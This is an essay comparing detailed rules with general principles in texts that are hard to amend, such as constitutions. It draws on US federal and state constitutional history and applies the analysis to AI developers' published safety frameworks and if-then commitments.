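# Detailed technical rules versus general principles in texts that are hard to amend

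## Entrenchment, general principles and detailed rules

The people who write constitutions, treaties, company charters and published safety policies want to limit what they or their successors will do later. They have to decide how much detail to include and how hard the text should be to change. Lawyers and political scientists have argued over both decisions since the eighteenth century, mostly about national and US state constitutions. The companies that build the most capable AI models have faced the same decisions since 2023, when they began to publish commitments on what they would do if their models became dangerous.

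### Why anyone would bind their successors

Entrenching a provision makes it harder to change than ordinary rules. Every law-making body has a usual procedure, which sets the quorum, the number of votes on each proposal and the number of office-holders who must agree. The legal scholar Nick Barber, in *Why entrench?* (2016), calls these the institution's default rules. An area of law is entrenched when the institution must follow a special, more arduous process to change it. Entrenchment is therefore a matter of degree and always relative to a baseline, which in Britain is the ordinary Act of Parliament. The Institute for Government's *Constitutional entrenchment* (2023) gives two examples of what would count as entrenchment there: requiring a two-thirds majority, and requiring the consent of the devolved legislatures.

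Requiring extra votes is only one way to entrench a rule. Perry (2015), in *Entrenching and Undercutting*, summarises Barber's three kinds of entrenchment. An institution may have to express itself in a particular form, deliberate for a certain time, or get wider agreement, either among its own members or from an outside body. Each kind addresses a different worry. A legislature that has to restate the arguments against a change is less likely to forget them, and one that has to wait is less likely to act in a moral panic. A national parliament that needs a region's consent to a change cannot impose the change on the region. Barber sees stability and the identity of the state as the two general reasons for entrenching anything. Promises are also entrenched for the sake of trust, since other people have little to rely on if a company or a government can withdraw a promise as soon as keeping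 it becomes burdensome.

Entrenchment also has drawbacks. Hohnerlein's *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* starts from the tension between entrenched norms and the democratic idea that new majorities may revise the laws. The drafters may also have been wrong, or circumstances may have changed since they wrote. Perry points out that institutions sometimes make a change easier than their default rules would, for instance by a fast-track procedure. He calls this "undercut". Some of the reasons for it mirror the reasons for entrenchment, since legislators can act too hastily in a panic but also too slowly in an emergency. Anyone who writes rules for a fast-moving technology has to weigh both dangers.

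### Rules, general principles and procedures

A rule settles in advance what people must do, with a number, a date or a named test. A general principle, which legal theorists also call a "standard", states an aim or a duty and leaves its application to later judgment. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour, which is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, which is a principle.

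Rules and principles differ in who decides what is required, and when. The drafter of a rule decides this when writing it. With a speed limit, for example, drivers know beforehand what the law allows, and a speed camera can check their compliance almost mechanically. With a principle, drivers have to work out for themselves what is required, and the authorities judge afterwards, case by case, whether they did so well.

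A procedure is a provision that sets out who decides, by what steps, and who must be told. It deserves its own category because it can be exact about the steps while leaving the outcome open.

An example from AI makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a developer worries that its next model could coach an untrained person through the making of a biological weapon, and wants to commit itself in writing. It could choose any of these wordings (the test and the figures are invented):

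- As a general principle: the company will not release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards keep the risk acceptably low.
- As a rule: the company will not release a model that scores above 60% on Biology Test 3 until ten outside testers have spent 200 hours trying to get weapons advice from it, and have failed.
- As a procedure: before each release, the company's safety officer will report in writing on whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. An outside reviewer will examine the report, the board will vote on the release, and the company will publish the report within thirty days.

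The rule leaves the company the least to argue about. But it depends on Biology Test 3, and if every new model scores 95% on that test, including models of no real use to a terrorist, the rule no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest. The principle does not go out of date in this way. Its weak point is the word "acceptably", because the wording lets the company decide what is acceptable. The procedure should also outlast any particular test, and it produces a record that others can examine. But the company could complete every step and still release a dangerous model.

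Real policies contain both kinds of provision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a principle close to the one above. The company, which develops the Claude models, undertakes not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". A later version includes a procedure. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, has been able to request outside review of the company's Risk Reports, its recurring published assessments of the dangers from its models. The Trust also approves the choice of reviewers, but the reviewers decide what to conclude.

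Rules and principles are two ends of a scale, as Schuett and colleagues stress. "AI systems should be safe and secure" is near the principles end. A requirement to evaluate every model for dangerous capabilities before release is closer to the rules end, and a requirement to do so by a named protocol is closer still. A text's position on this scale is its specificity, meaning how far the text itself settles the details. Specificity is related to length but distinct from it. A speed limit is highly specific and fits on a road sign, and a hundred-page charter can be vague throughout.

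### Specificity and difficulty of amendment

How specific a text is and how hard it is to amend are different things, but they are easy to confuse because the most famous constitution, that of the United States, is both general and hard to change. It has 27 amendments, while the fifty state constitutions have an average of 115 each, according to *Learning from State Constitutional Amendments* (Bannon, 2023). The state constitutions are also nearly four times as long on average, and often resemble statutes. The one in Texas, for example, authorises cash machines.

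State constitutions are more detailed than the federal one, and most are also easier to amend. A federal amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress, or a convention called by two-thirds of the states, and then the approval of three-quarters of the states. In the states, the legislature proposes an amendment, in a substantial minority of them by simple majority, and the voters then decide in every state but Delaware. In 18 states, voters can also put an amendment on the ballot without the legislature. It takes more evidence than the amendment totals to tell whether the detail or the easier procedure accounts for the states' many amendments.

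A text can be amended often and still last. The Massachusetts constitution has been in force since 1780, longer than the federal one. It has been amended 120 times, or roughly once every two years, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *State Constitutions* (2017).

Since specificity and difficulty of amendment can vary separately, there are four combinations:

| | Hard to amend | Easy to amend |
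|---|---|---|
| General | The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection of the laws | Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI likely to cause overall harm |
| Specific | The US Constitution's minimum age of 35 for a president | Ohio's constitutional rules for drawing electoral districts |

The US Constitution, which appears twice in the table, is mostly general, but its clause on the president's age is as exact as anything in the Texas constitution. That clause is also as hard to amend as the general ones, requiring a two-thirds majority to propose a change and three-quarters of the states to ratify it. It therefore makes more sense to consider single provisions than whole documents.

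The guarantee of equal protection shows how a general provision can remain in use without amendment as judges change how they apply it. It dates from 1868, and in 2015 the Supreme Court relied on it in striking down state bans on same-sex marriage, some of which were specific provisions of state constitutions. Google's pledge is just as general, but Google wrote it alone and can rewrite it without anyone's consent. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, read the pledge as a limit on acceptable risk, "albeit a very vague one", since the company promised to go ahead with a risky application only where it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

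Much of the disagreement over how to write lasting texts is about which of these combinations to aim for. Constitutional theorists have mostly favoured general provisions that are hard to amend. Versteeg and Zackin (2016), in *Constitutions Unentrenched*, describe this as a consensus and challenge it. They find that most democratic constitutions today are frequently revised, and they argue that people who distrust judges and officials give them highly specific instructions and update these as circumstances change. That is a case for texts that are specific and easy to amend. Other writers favour provisions that are specific and hard to amend, because they want a few precise limits that the people restrained by them cannot change.

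A text can also mix these approaches through a tiered design, in which different parts have different amendment rules. A general duty can then be hard to change while the numbers that implement it stay easy to adjust. The constitutional scholar Rosalind Dixon, reviewing Versteeg and Zackin's article for Jotwell in 2016, doubted whether specific and flexible constitutions can stand alone. She suggested that they work when nested inside something more abstract and more entrenched, as state constitutions are inside the federal one. A provision that is both general and easy to amend is the least useful for binding a successor, who can reinterpret it or, failing that, replace it.

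### What AI developers have committed themselves to

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from its models. It describes the tests the developer intends to run and the safeguards it intends to adopt as its models become more capable. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. By November 2025, at least twelve companies had one, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025); the number had more than doubled that year.

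Most frontier AI safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks. One in Anthropic's policy at the time was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This wording falls between a rule and a principle. It specifies the kinds of user and weapon, but somebody still has to decide how much help is significant.

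Legislators have mostly used thresholds based on compute, the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues consider training compute easy to measure but a very imperfect proxy for danger. In principle they would prefer thresholds stated directly as risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, but nobody can yet estimate those reliably for AI. Capability thresholds are a compromise, because capabilities indicate danger better than compute does and are easier for developers to test for than risk.

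Developers turn a threshold into an obligation with an if-then commitment, a promise to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and it must store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot yet do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development as the threshold comes near.

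If-then commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about the future can sign the same one. Those who expect dangerous models soon will expect the commitment to bring strong safeguards soon, while those who think such models are decades away will expect it to require little beyond some testing. But acting on the commitment requires an evaluation, a test of what a model can do. The most direct test is unacceptable because it would mean letting novices try to build and release a real weapon, so developers use easier substitutes, such as questions on biology and chemistry. An if-then commitment can therefore be loose or exact at three separate points: the capability it names, the evaluation that detects the capability, and the safeguards that follow.

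All of this is company policy, which the company can revise. Anthropic (2026) calls its RSP a "voluntary framework". All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include provisions for updating them. Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by July 2026 and no longer contained its commitment to pause. That month, Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that an outside panel had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their pause commitments.

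California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though each developer still chooses its own thresholds. Apart from such legal requirements, these policies can have at most what Perry calls conventional entrenchment, in which unwritten expectations make a change harder although no law prevents it. Employees, customers and the press may punish a company for weakening a safety promise, but they cannot veto the new version.

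A legislature could make safety commitments harder to change by writing a capability threshold into a statute, and a company could do so by giving an outside body a veto over changes to its framework. It is unclear whether commitments that name particular thresholds and evaluation methods would last if they were entrenched like this, or whether only general duties and procedures can last while the technology changes this fast.

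## The case for entrenching only general principles

People who favour a short, general text that is hard to change usually start from the fact that drafters cannot know the circumstances in which their successors will apply it. The more drafters settle in advance, the more they are likely to get wrong, and a strict amendment procedure makes the mistakes hard to correct. Edmund Randolph, a Virginia delegate to the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787, recommended including "essential principles only" in an outline for the committee that prepared the first full draft. Otherwise, he warned, the drafters would clog the operations of government by making permanent what ought to adapt to "times and events". The outline appears in the Quill Project's *U.S. Constitutional Convention 1787 (2021 Edition)* (2021).

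Randolph also wanted "simple and precise language", and parts of his outline are exact. Members of the lower house would have to be at least 25 and would serve for two years, while senators would serve for six. Senators would also need property, but he left the amount blank. He described the legislature's powers much more generally, for instance "to regulate commerce". So even an advocate of essential principles expected specific rules for who holds office and for how long. His advice matters most for what a government may do with its powers, since circumstances change most there.

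### Marshall's "great outlines"

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). Congress had chartered the Bank of the United States, and Maryland taxed the bank's branch in the state. Maryland's lawyers argued that Congress had no power to create a bank because the Constitution's list of powers does not mention one. Marshall agreed that the list mentions no bank, but he thought nobody should expect it to. In his view, a constitution that spelled out every part of every power, and all the means of carrying it out, would have "the prolixity of a legal code", and the public would probably never understand it. He concluded that a constitution should mark only the "great outlines" and name the important objects, leaving later readers to deduce the rest.

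Marshall also argued that, because the framers meant the Constitution to last "for ages to come", it would have been unwise to set fixed rules for "exigencies which, if foreseen at all, must have been seen dimly". Legislators can deal with these better as they arise, drawing on experience. Unlike the argument about readability, this one depends on entrenchment. The public will struggle to read a long code even if a legislature can easily amend it, but a failure of foresight does lasting damage only if it is hard to correct.

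Marshall could point to experience under the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that bound the states together before the Constitution. The Articles gave Congress only the powers they expressly granted. Congress set up a bank anyway, claiming it was necessary, and in Marshall's view perhaps exceeded its powers. The drafters of the Tenth Amendment later reserved to the states and the people whatever powers the national government lacked, but they left out the word "expressly". Marshall thought this was probably because the word had caused trouble under the Articles. If the need is pressing enough, officials may break a strict rule, and the rest of the text then loses some of its authority too.

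Marshall read Congress's powers broadly. He held that if Congress pursues a legitimate end within the scope of the Constitution, it may choose any appropriate means that the Constitution does not prohibit. The bank passed this test, as did many powers that people already took for granted. For example, Congress had inferred from its power to establish post offices and post roads that it could carry the mail and punish those who robbed it.

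Marshall was explaining how to read an existing constitution, but some later theorists consider generality part of a constitution's purpose. Lawrence Sager (1995), in *The Dead Hand and Constitutional Amendment*, treats the clauses of the US Constitution that protect liberty as general principles of political justice, and holds that constitutionalism aims to bring the country closer to justice. If he is right, a list of the injustices that the drafters knew about would be a poor substitute for such principles, because later generations may recognise others. The men who wrote the guarantee of equal protection in the 1860s, for example, did not have same-sex marriage in mind. Sager's view is one form of the theorists' consensus that Versteeg and Zackin challenge.

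Generality can also help a text survive when politics, rather than a special procedure, makes it hard to amend. Thomas Merrill (2018), in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, counts the Sherman Antitrust Act among America's "highly unamendable" texts, although Congress could change it by ordinary legislation. He thinks political polarisation is making the problem worse. The Act, passed in 1890, bans contracts "in restraint of trade" without listing them, and courts have since applied it to oil, telephones and software.

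### How long a rule must last to be worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) compared rules with general principles by the work each requires. He was writing about legal commands in general, whether entrenched or not. Rules typically take more work to create, because lawmakers have to decide the content beforehand, while general principles tend to take more work to use, because individuals and courts have to decide the content each time. A rule is therefore most worth writing when the same question comes up often, since lawmakers can answer it once for everyone.

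Rules can also affect behaviour more than principles do. Kaplow argued that if people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to do what the lawmakers wanted than under a principle whose content is decided only after they have acted.

He also separated when lawmakers settle the content from how much detail they include. A rule can be crude, like a single speed limit for every road, or complex, with different limits for lorries, fog and school hours. The crude rule forbids some harmless driving and allows some dangerous driving. Drafters can reduce these errors by adding detail, but each added detail can go out of date.

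In an entrenched text, replacing a rule means amending the text as well as working out the new rule. An example, which is not Kaplow's and uses invented numbers, shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the drafters of a charter are choosing between a general principle and a rule. Working out the rule takes 10 units of time and effort. People apply the provision 20 times a year, and the rule saves 1 unit each time compared with the principle, so it saves 20 units a year. When circumstances change and the rule stops working, somebody has to work out a new one, which takes another 10 units, and get it through the amendment procedure, which takes 100. The new rule takes 110 units in all, so it must last 110 ÷ 20 = 5.5 years to save as much as it took. If amendment took no effort, the new rule would need to last only half a year.

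A rule in the original text does no better over its lifetime. It needs no amendment to get in, but somebody has to pay for one to get it out. The time a rule must last also depends heavily on how often people use it:

| Applications a year | If amendment is free | If amendment costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 55 years |
| 20 | 6 months | 5.5 years |
| 200 | 18 days | about 7 months |

Now suppose the rules govern a technology that changes so fast that each rule is obsolete after two years. With 20 applications a year, a rule saves 40 over its life. If amendment is free, the net gain is 30. If amendment costs 100, the net loss is 70, so replacing an obsolete rule would not be worthwhile, and it would probably stay in the text. Even if it did harm worth 5 a year, the benefit of removing it would take 20 years to cover the cost of amendment.

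The example assumes that a rule gives the right answers while it lasts and that every application matters equally. Neither assumption is safe for AI. A developer releases only a few frontier models a year, which favours a principle, but a rule that prevented a single disastrous release could be worthwhile for that alone. The arithmetic is also an argument only against entrenching rules, so someone could accept it and keep the rules in a text that is easier to amend. A defender of the short, rigid text needs a separate reason for the rigidity, such as the trust that comes from a promise its author cannot easily withdraw.

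### Twenty dollars and 115 degrees

Inflation can make fixed dollar amounts obsolete, and they are harder to update in a constitution than in an ordinary statute. The Seventh Amendment of 1791 preserves the right to a jury in certain federal civil cases "where the value in Controversy shall exceed twenty dollars" (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*). Twenty dollars in 1800 bought about as much as $360 did in 2023. The drafters presumably wanted to keep petty disputes away from juries, but the figure still applies and now excludes almost nothing. By contrast, Congress has raised the statutory minimum for taking most disputes between citizens of different states to federal court from $500 in 1789 to $75,000 today.

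Article XX, section 2 of the *Oklahoma Constitution* (Oklahoma Senate, 2022), a favourite example of absurd constitutional detail, sets the flash test for kerosene used in lamps at 115 degrees Fahrenheit. The flash point is the lowest temperature at which an oil gives off enough vapour to catch fire, and mixing in gasoline lowers it. Avery and Peters (2004), in *Oklahoma's Statutory Constitution*, trace the rule to the years before statehood, when dishonest sellers stretched their kerosene with gasoline. One such mixture exploded and destroyed a substantial part of the town of Orlando. Attempts to tighten the regulations had failed, so the drafters put a number in the constitution as a safeguard.

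But the section begins with the words "Until changed by the Legislature". A 1990 statute, in LegalFix's *§25-34. "Kerosene" defined* (2019), cites this authority and sets the minimum flash point at 100 degrees. The constitution still contains the old figure, but the legislature could replace it without a constitutional amendment. The kerosene clause is therefore good evidence that technical detail goes out of date, but it doesn't show that entrenching detail does harm, because the figure was never entrenched.

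Oklahoma's taxes are a better example of the harm. In 1936 voters reserved the state's 2 per cent sales tax for the welfare department, and according to Avery and Peters, each such reservation required new ballot measures to pay for other needs. Over time, the state often needed a popular vote to raise money for schools or roads. Those votes were hard to win because, until 1974, a measure needed a majority of everyone who voted in the election, including people who left that question blank. Under this rule, 31 constitutional amendments failed even though most people who voted on them were in favour.

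### The power of the interpreter

General wording shifts decisions from a text's writers to its interpreters. James Madison, one of the Constitution's main drafters, complained of this within months of Marshall's ruling, in a letter to the Virginia judge Spencer Roane that Google Arts & Culture reproduces. He wrote that everything in economic life affects everything else, so a power over one thing can grow into a power over all the others unless something definite limits it. Legislators can also choose what to call an end and what to call a means. The British Parliament had presented its levies on American commerce as taxes or as trade regulation, as it suited.

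Marshall had said that the Court would strike down a law if Congress used its powers as a pretext for an aim outside them. Madison gave the example of a tobacco monopoly. If Congress granted the monopoly merely to enrich its holder, the Court could act. But the old French government had granted monopolies to create large private fortunes from which the state could borrow, and the Constitution allows Congress to borrow money. If Congress gave that as its reason, the only question left would be whether a monopoly was a sensible means, which Marshall had said was for Congress to judge. No court could then enforce the limit on Congress, even though it would remain in the text.

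Madison thought that if Congress had too little power, the people should give it more by amending the Constitution. He also doubted that the states would have ratified the Constitution if they had known how broadly the Supreme Court would read it. His remedy works only where amendment is practical. In that case, a text's drafters can overrule an interpretation they dislike, and interpreters who know this will tend to stay closer to the drafters' wishes. Interpreters of a general text that is almost impossible to amend have wide discretion and little fear of being overruled.

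Defenders of general texts can reply that this discretion narrows with use. Courts decide particular cases, give reasons and mostly follow their earlier decisions, so words that were open at first acquire a fairly definite meaning. Madison expected that some terms would need "a regular course of practice" to settle them, and he complained that Marshall had announced a broad doctrine instead of letting the meaning emerge case by case. Marshall also relied on practice. He noted that the first Congress had debated the bank thoroughly before creating it, and that a short time without a bank, after the charter expired, had persuaded many opponents that the country needed one. Madison had opposed the first bank in Congress in 1791, but as president he signed the second bank's charter in 1816 because he thought practice had settled the constitutional question.

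If the reply is right, it also strengthens the economic argument. A general principle becomes cheaper to apply as decisions accumulate, so using a detailed rule instead saves less. If the saving in the worked example fell from 1 to 0.5 per application, an entrenched rule would have to last 11 years to pay for itself instead of 5.5.

### When a company interprets its own text

The reply depends on who interprets the text. Maryland and the bank's side argued their case before a court that neither controlled, and the court published its reasons. An AI developer that promises to keep risks "below acceptable levels" decides for itself what is acceptable. Outsiders usually have no way to bring a case against its reading. The company can also rewrite the promise, and it need not give reasons or read the words the same way next time.

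Marshall thought some holders of broad powers deserved more trust than others. He was content to leave a state's power to tax its own people without a fixed limit, because legislators who tax too heavily have to face the voters who pay. But he would not let Maryland tax the national bank, which Congress had created to benefit people in all the states, most of whom had no say in Maryland's legislature. An AI developer is in much the same position as Maryland was, because if one of its models caused a catastrophe, most of the victims would have had no say in the decision to release it.

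The bank's own charter set out its main duties without listing where its branches should be. Marshall thought it safe to leave that choice to the bank because the government kept the right to require a branch wherever one was necessary. A general duty might work similarly for an AI developer if an outside body could overrule the company's reading of it.

Without such a body, a company's practice can still help settle what general principles mean. If a company publishes its reasons for each release, outsiders can compare them, and the company will face awkward questions if it accepts a risk it called unacceptable a year earlier. Outside reviewers, like those who may now examine Anthropic's Risk Reports, can make the record more reliable. Since California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, a court may eventually have to decide what some of the general words mean.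 Until then, a company's past decisions are not legal precedents, because nobody can make the company follow them.

Timing is another difficulty. When a court decides after an accident that someone drove unreasonably fast, it can award the victim compensation, and other drivers can learn from the case. If an AI model helps someone start a pandemic, a finding that the risk was unacceptable comes too late, and there may have been no earlier case to learn from. For a general duty to prevent the release of such a model, someone outside the company needs to interpret the duty before the release. Whether developers have kept to their general duties without an outside interpreter has to be judged from their record.

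## The case for detailed texts that are amended often

People who distrust interpreters can also write detailed constitutions, which leave less to interpret, and keep them easy to amend, so that an outdated number or a court's unwelcome reading can be corrected quickly. Lawyers often deride such constitutions as cluttered or too much like statutes. Mila Versteeg and Emily Zackin defend them, arguing that a constitution's purpose is to limit the government and that detailed, easily amended text is a way to do this, as entrenchment is.

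### What most constitutions look like

Versteeg and Zackin, in *American Constitutional Exceptionalism Revisited* (2014), compared the world's national constitutions with every US state constitution in force between 1776 and 2011, hand-coding the state texts. Today's state constitutions average 36,333 words and national ones 21,960, while the US Constitution has 7,762.

A text can be long because it covers many subjects or because it treats each one in detail, so they also compared provisions on the same subject. The US Constitution sets up the federal courts in 291 words. Alabama's equivalent provisions take almost 3,000 words and Ecuador's almost 4,000, though their courts do not have a wider range of tasks. These comparisons are only illustrations, and the word counts are the main evidence on specificity.

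They measured revision as the share of years in which a state or country amended or replaced its constitution. They counted amendment and replacement together because some new constitutions differ little from the ones they replace. Louisiana's constitution of 1861, for example, was the 1852 text with "Confederate States" in place of "United States". The average was 35 per cent of years for the 44 states with data and 21 per cent for countries, against 7 per cent for the US Constitution. The measure does not reflect how much changed in a year, so 1978, when North Dakota adopted 47 amendments, counts the same as a year in which a state altered a single clause.

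The American states moved towards detail early. Most states at the time adopted new constitutions between 1844 and 1853. Many nineteenth-century conventions met after legislatures had borrowed disastrously, and they responded by capping state debt and forbidding states to finance public works. Many countries followed later. Labour rights such as a minimum wage or a maximum working day spread through state constitutions from the 1860s, but national constitutions rarely included them before the 1930s. In their 2016 article, Versteeg and Zackin examined the periods when different regions gave up highly entrenched constitutions, and found that drafters each time were trying to limit the discretion of the people who would interpret and apply the text.

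The legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Eric Posner have a less flattering explanation for the American states. They argue that state drafters can be lax, and fill their texts with minor matters, because the federal Constitution already restrains state governments. Versteeg and Zackin reply that national constitutions are also long and often revised, although no higher constitution restrains national governments. This is a good reply, but Ginsburg and Posner may still be partly right, because state constitutions are longer than national ones and change more often, as their theory would predict.

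### Distrust, detail and revision

Versteeg and Zackin borrow from economics the idea of a principal, who gives instructions, and an agent, who may not follow them faithfully. In their account, citizens are the principal, and legislators, governors and judges are all agents, though the usual theory of constitutions treats judges as the people's watchdogs.

A general clause gives an unfaithful agent wide discretion. A legislature with a duty to support education can spend very little and claim to have complied, and a court can read the clause more broadly or narrowly than its drafters intended. The drafters of India's constitution and of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms both avoided the American phrase "due process of law", which they feared would give judges too much discretion.

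Citizens can reduce a government's discretion by giving it precise instructions. Costa Rica's constitution requires the state to spend at least 6 per cent of gross domestic product on public education, so a government that spends 4 per cent cannot plausibly claim to have complied. In 1988 Minnesota created an environmental trust fund by constitutional amendment, and a later amendment required the state to put 40 per cent of its lottery proceeds into the fund.

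Agreeing on a number is harder than agreeing on a principle, but easy amendment lowers the stakes because the losing side can try again and everyone can correct a mistake. Easy amendment also shortens the time a rule must last to be worth writing, as in the worked example based on Kaplow's analysis.

Citizens then keep the instructions up to date, partly by overruling the officials and judges who act for them. In 1980 the highest court in Massachusetts held that the death penalty violated the state constitution. Two years later the state amended the constitution so that no provision could be read as prohibiting the death penalty. Opponents of a US Supreme Court ruling on the federal Constitution have usually had to wait for new judges rather than amend the text.

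Such texts tend to become even more detailed over time. When one group gets its policy into the constitution, others ask for theirs, sometimes to counteract the first. Alabama's constitution grew from 30,747 words in 1901, when the state adopted it, to 340,136 by the time of the 2014 study. Alabama is an extreme case because it writes many county policies into its state constitution.

### Clauses that command and clauses that shield

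Labour unions used state constitutions in this way around 1900, when many of their members believed that big business controlled the state governments. Some of the resulting clauses command the legislature to act. Oklahoma's constitution, for instance, requires the legislature to pass laws protecting the health and safety of workers in factories, in mines and on railways. Another section sets an eight-hour day for underground miners directly, so they did not have to wait for a statute.

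If a legislature ignores a constitutional command, someone else has to enforce it. Florida's constitution guaranteed public employees the right to bargain collectively, but the legislature had not passed a law to implement this right. In 1972 the state's supreme court warned that if the legislature did not act within a reasonable time, the judges would write the guidelines themselves. Citizens who distrust both legislators and judges may therefore have to rely on one to control the other.

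Other labour clauses shield legislation from the courts. In 1911 New York's highest court struck down the state's compulsory scheme for compensating injured workers. Two years later the voters approved an amendment providing that nothing in the state constitution limits the legislature's power to pass such laws. A clause Ohio adopted in 1912 permits laws on working hours, minimum wages and workers' welfare, and adds that "no other provision of the constitution shall impair or limit this power".

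A command reduces the legislature's discretion, while a shield increases it. Rosalind Dixon, in a review for Jotwell, suggested that shields may have different origins from commands. Their supporters may think that legislatures rather than courts should decide certain questions, or may want to protect a policy they like from a hostile court. Ohio's workers gained nothing from their clause unless the legislature used its power. Versteeg and Zackin's picture of citizens who distrust all their officials therefore fits Oklahoma's command better than Ohio's shield, which restrains only judges.

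A provision in a state constitution that protects a law from challenge also does not prevent courts from striking it down under the federal Constitution. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court relied on the federal guarantee of due process to strike down a limit on bakers' working hours.

### Whether the model can stand alone

Dixon doubts that a detailed and flexible constitution can survive without something more entrenched around it. One of her reasons is that citizens may not understand a very long text, and so may not identify with it or defend it. If she is right, countries and states would replace very long constitutions more often than short ones.

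Versteeg and Zackin report that the median American state constitution has lasted 44 years and the median national one only 19, although state constitutions are longer and change more often. This does not necessarily count against Dixon's theory. American states belong to a stable federation and do not have coups or wars of independence, so their constitutions may last because they operate under the federal one, as her theory would lead one to expect.

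She also points out that detailed provisions can conflict, and that courts then have to choose between them. In Massachusetts, for example, the legislature passed a new death penalty law after the 1982 amendment closed off one line of reasoning against the penalty. In 1984 the state's highest court struck down the law under other clauses of the same constitution. Only defendants who insisted on a trial risked execution under the law, and the court held that this put unfair pressure on them to plead guilty.

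Dixon also cites Brazil, which has amended its 1988 constitution many times but has almost never changed the basic structure. Detail and frequent change may be common mainly in policy provisions, while the core stays general and stable. Dixon and Landau treat this mixture as a third model, the tiered design. If Dixon and Landau are right, Versteeg and Zackin's account of how a constitution can restrain officials applies to only part of it, and the rest may need to work differently.

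### Do detailed constitutions restrain governments?

If detailed instructions leave officials less room, governments with longer constitutions should lose more constitutional cases. In *The Role of Constitutional Features in Judicial Review* (2018), the political scientist Adam Brown tested this on every state except Alabama. He counted the cases between 1995 and 1998 in which each state's supreme court struck down a state action for violating the state constitution. The totals ranged from 0 to 16 and averaged 4.5.

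Brown expected more of these rulings in states that rarely amend their constitutions, because old limits fit modern policies badly. He also expected more under young constitutions, which are more likely to contain drafting errors, fragile compromises and clauses that no court has yet interpreted.

Frequent amendment may prevent adverse rulings, but an adverse ruling can also provoke an amendment, as in Massachusetts, so the effect of amendments on rulings is hard to isolate. A simple regression showed no clear effect. Brown then used instruments, which are features that influence how often a state amends its constitution but should not otherwise affect its court's rulings. He chose the size of the legislature, any limit on the number of amendments it can propose at one election, and whether proposing one takes more than a simple majority vote. These allowed him to estimate the effect of amendments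 on rulings separately from the reverse effect.

The table gives his estimates for a state that moves from the 25th to the 75th percentile on one feature while the others stay at their medians:

| Feature | Change | Predicted rulings against the state, 1995–98 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14,630 to 31,550 words | 0.9 to 6.3 |
| Amendments in four years | 2 to 8 | 6.8 to 0.7 |
| Age | 37 to 129 years | 6.5 to 3.5 |

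Of the two results that matter most here, the one for length is more reliable. It also appears in the simple regression, and the overall pattern faded when Brown counted rulings under the federal Constitution instead. The result for amendments depends on weak instruments. A statistic measuring their strength was 2.4 for these three features alone, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. Brown got similar results with a method better suited to weak instruments, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the data cover only 49 states and four years of rulings.

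Brown's finding on length supports the idea that details bind, though judges had to enforce them. The finding on amendments is harder to interpret. States that amend often may lose fewer cases because their officials have clear, current instructions and follow them. Judges may also hold back because they fear that the legislature will retaliate with an amendment, as the political scientist Laura Langer has argued. Or the legislature may have changed the constitution to suit its own laws. Brown notes that 89 per cent of the amendments adopted between 1994 and 2013 originated in state legislatures.

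### Who can amend

When legislators write most of the amendments, they are in effect writing their own instructions. Versteeg and Zackin's model still holds if someone else must approve the amendments, and every state except Delaware requires voters to do so. A legislature that wants to escape a debt limit, for example, has to persuade the voters whom the limit protects.

A veto lets voters keep existing limits but not add new ones that the legislature dislikes. To add those, voters must be able to propose amendments themselves, as they can in 18 states, or call a convention. According to Versteeg and Zackin, 12 state constitutions require the legislature to ask voters at fixed intervals of seven to twenty years whether they want a convention. SCOCAblog's *California’s Constitution is Not the Longest* similarly argues that California's voters need a quick and easy way to amend the constitution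 to keep up with the legislature, which may do anything that no higher law forbids and constantly passes new laws.

Easy amendment by voters has problems. Mike Gatto, then a member of California's legislature, complained in 2014 that anyone with enough money to gather signatures could put an amendment on the ballot. Voters can also remove limits on the powerful. In 2007 Venezuelans rejected a package of amendments that would have abolished the presidential term limit, but in 2009 they voted to abolish it after President Hugo Chávez asked again. Versteeg and Zackin also accept that the model may protect minorities poorly, since it serves the majority that votes on amendments. Opponents of same-sex marriage, for example, won nearly thirty state amendments restricting marriage to heterosexual couples. The two scholars describe the model without claiming it is better than entrenchment.

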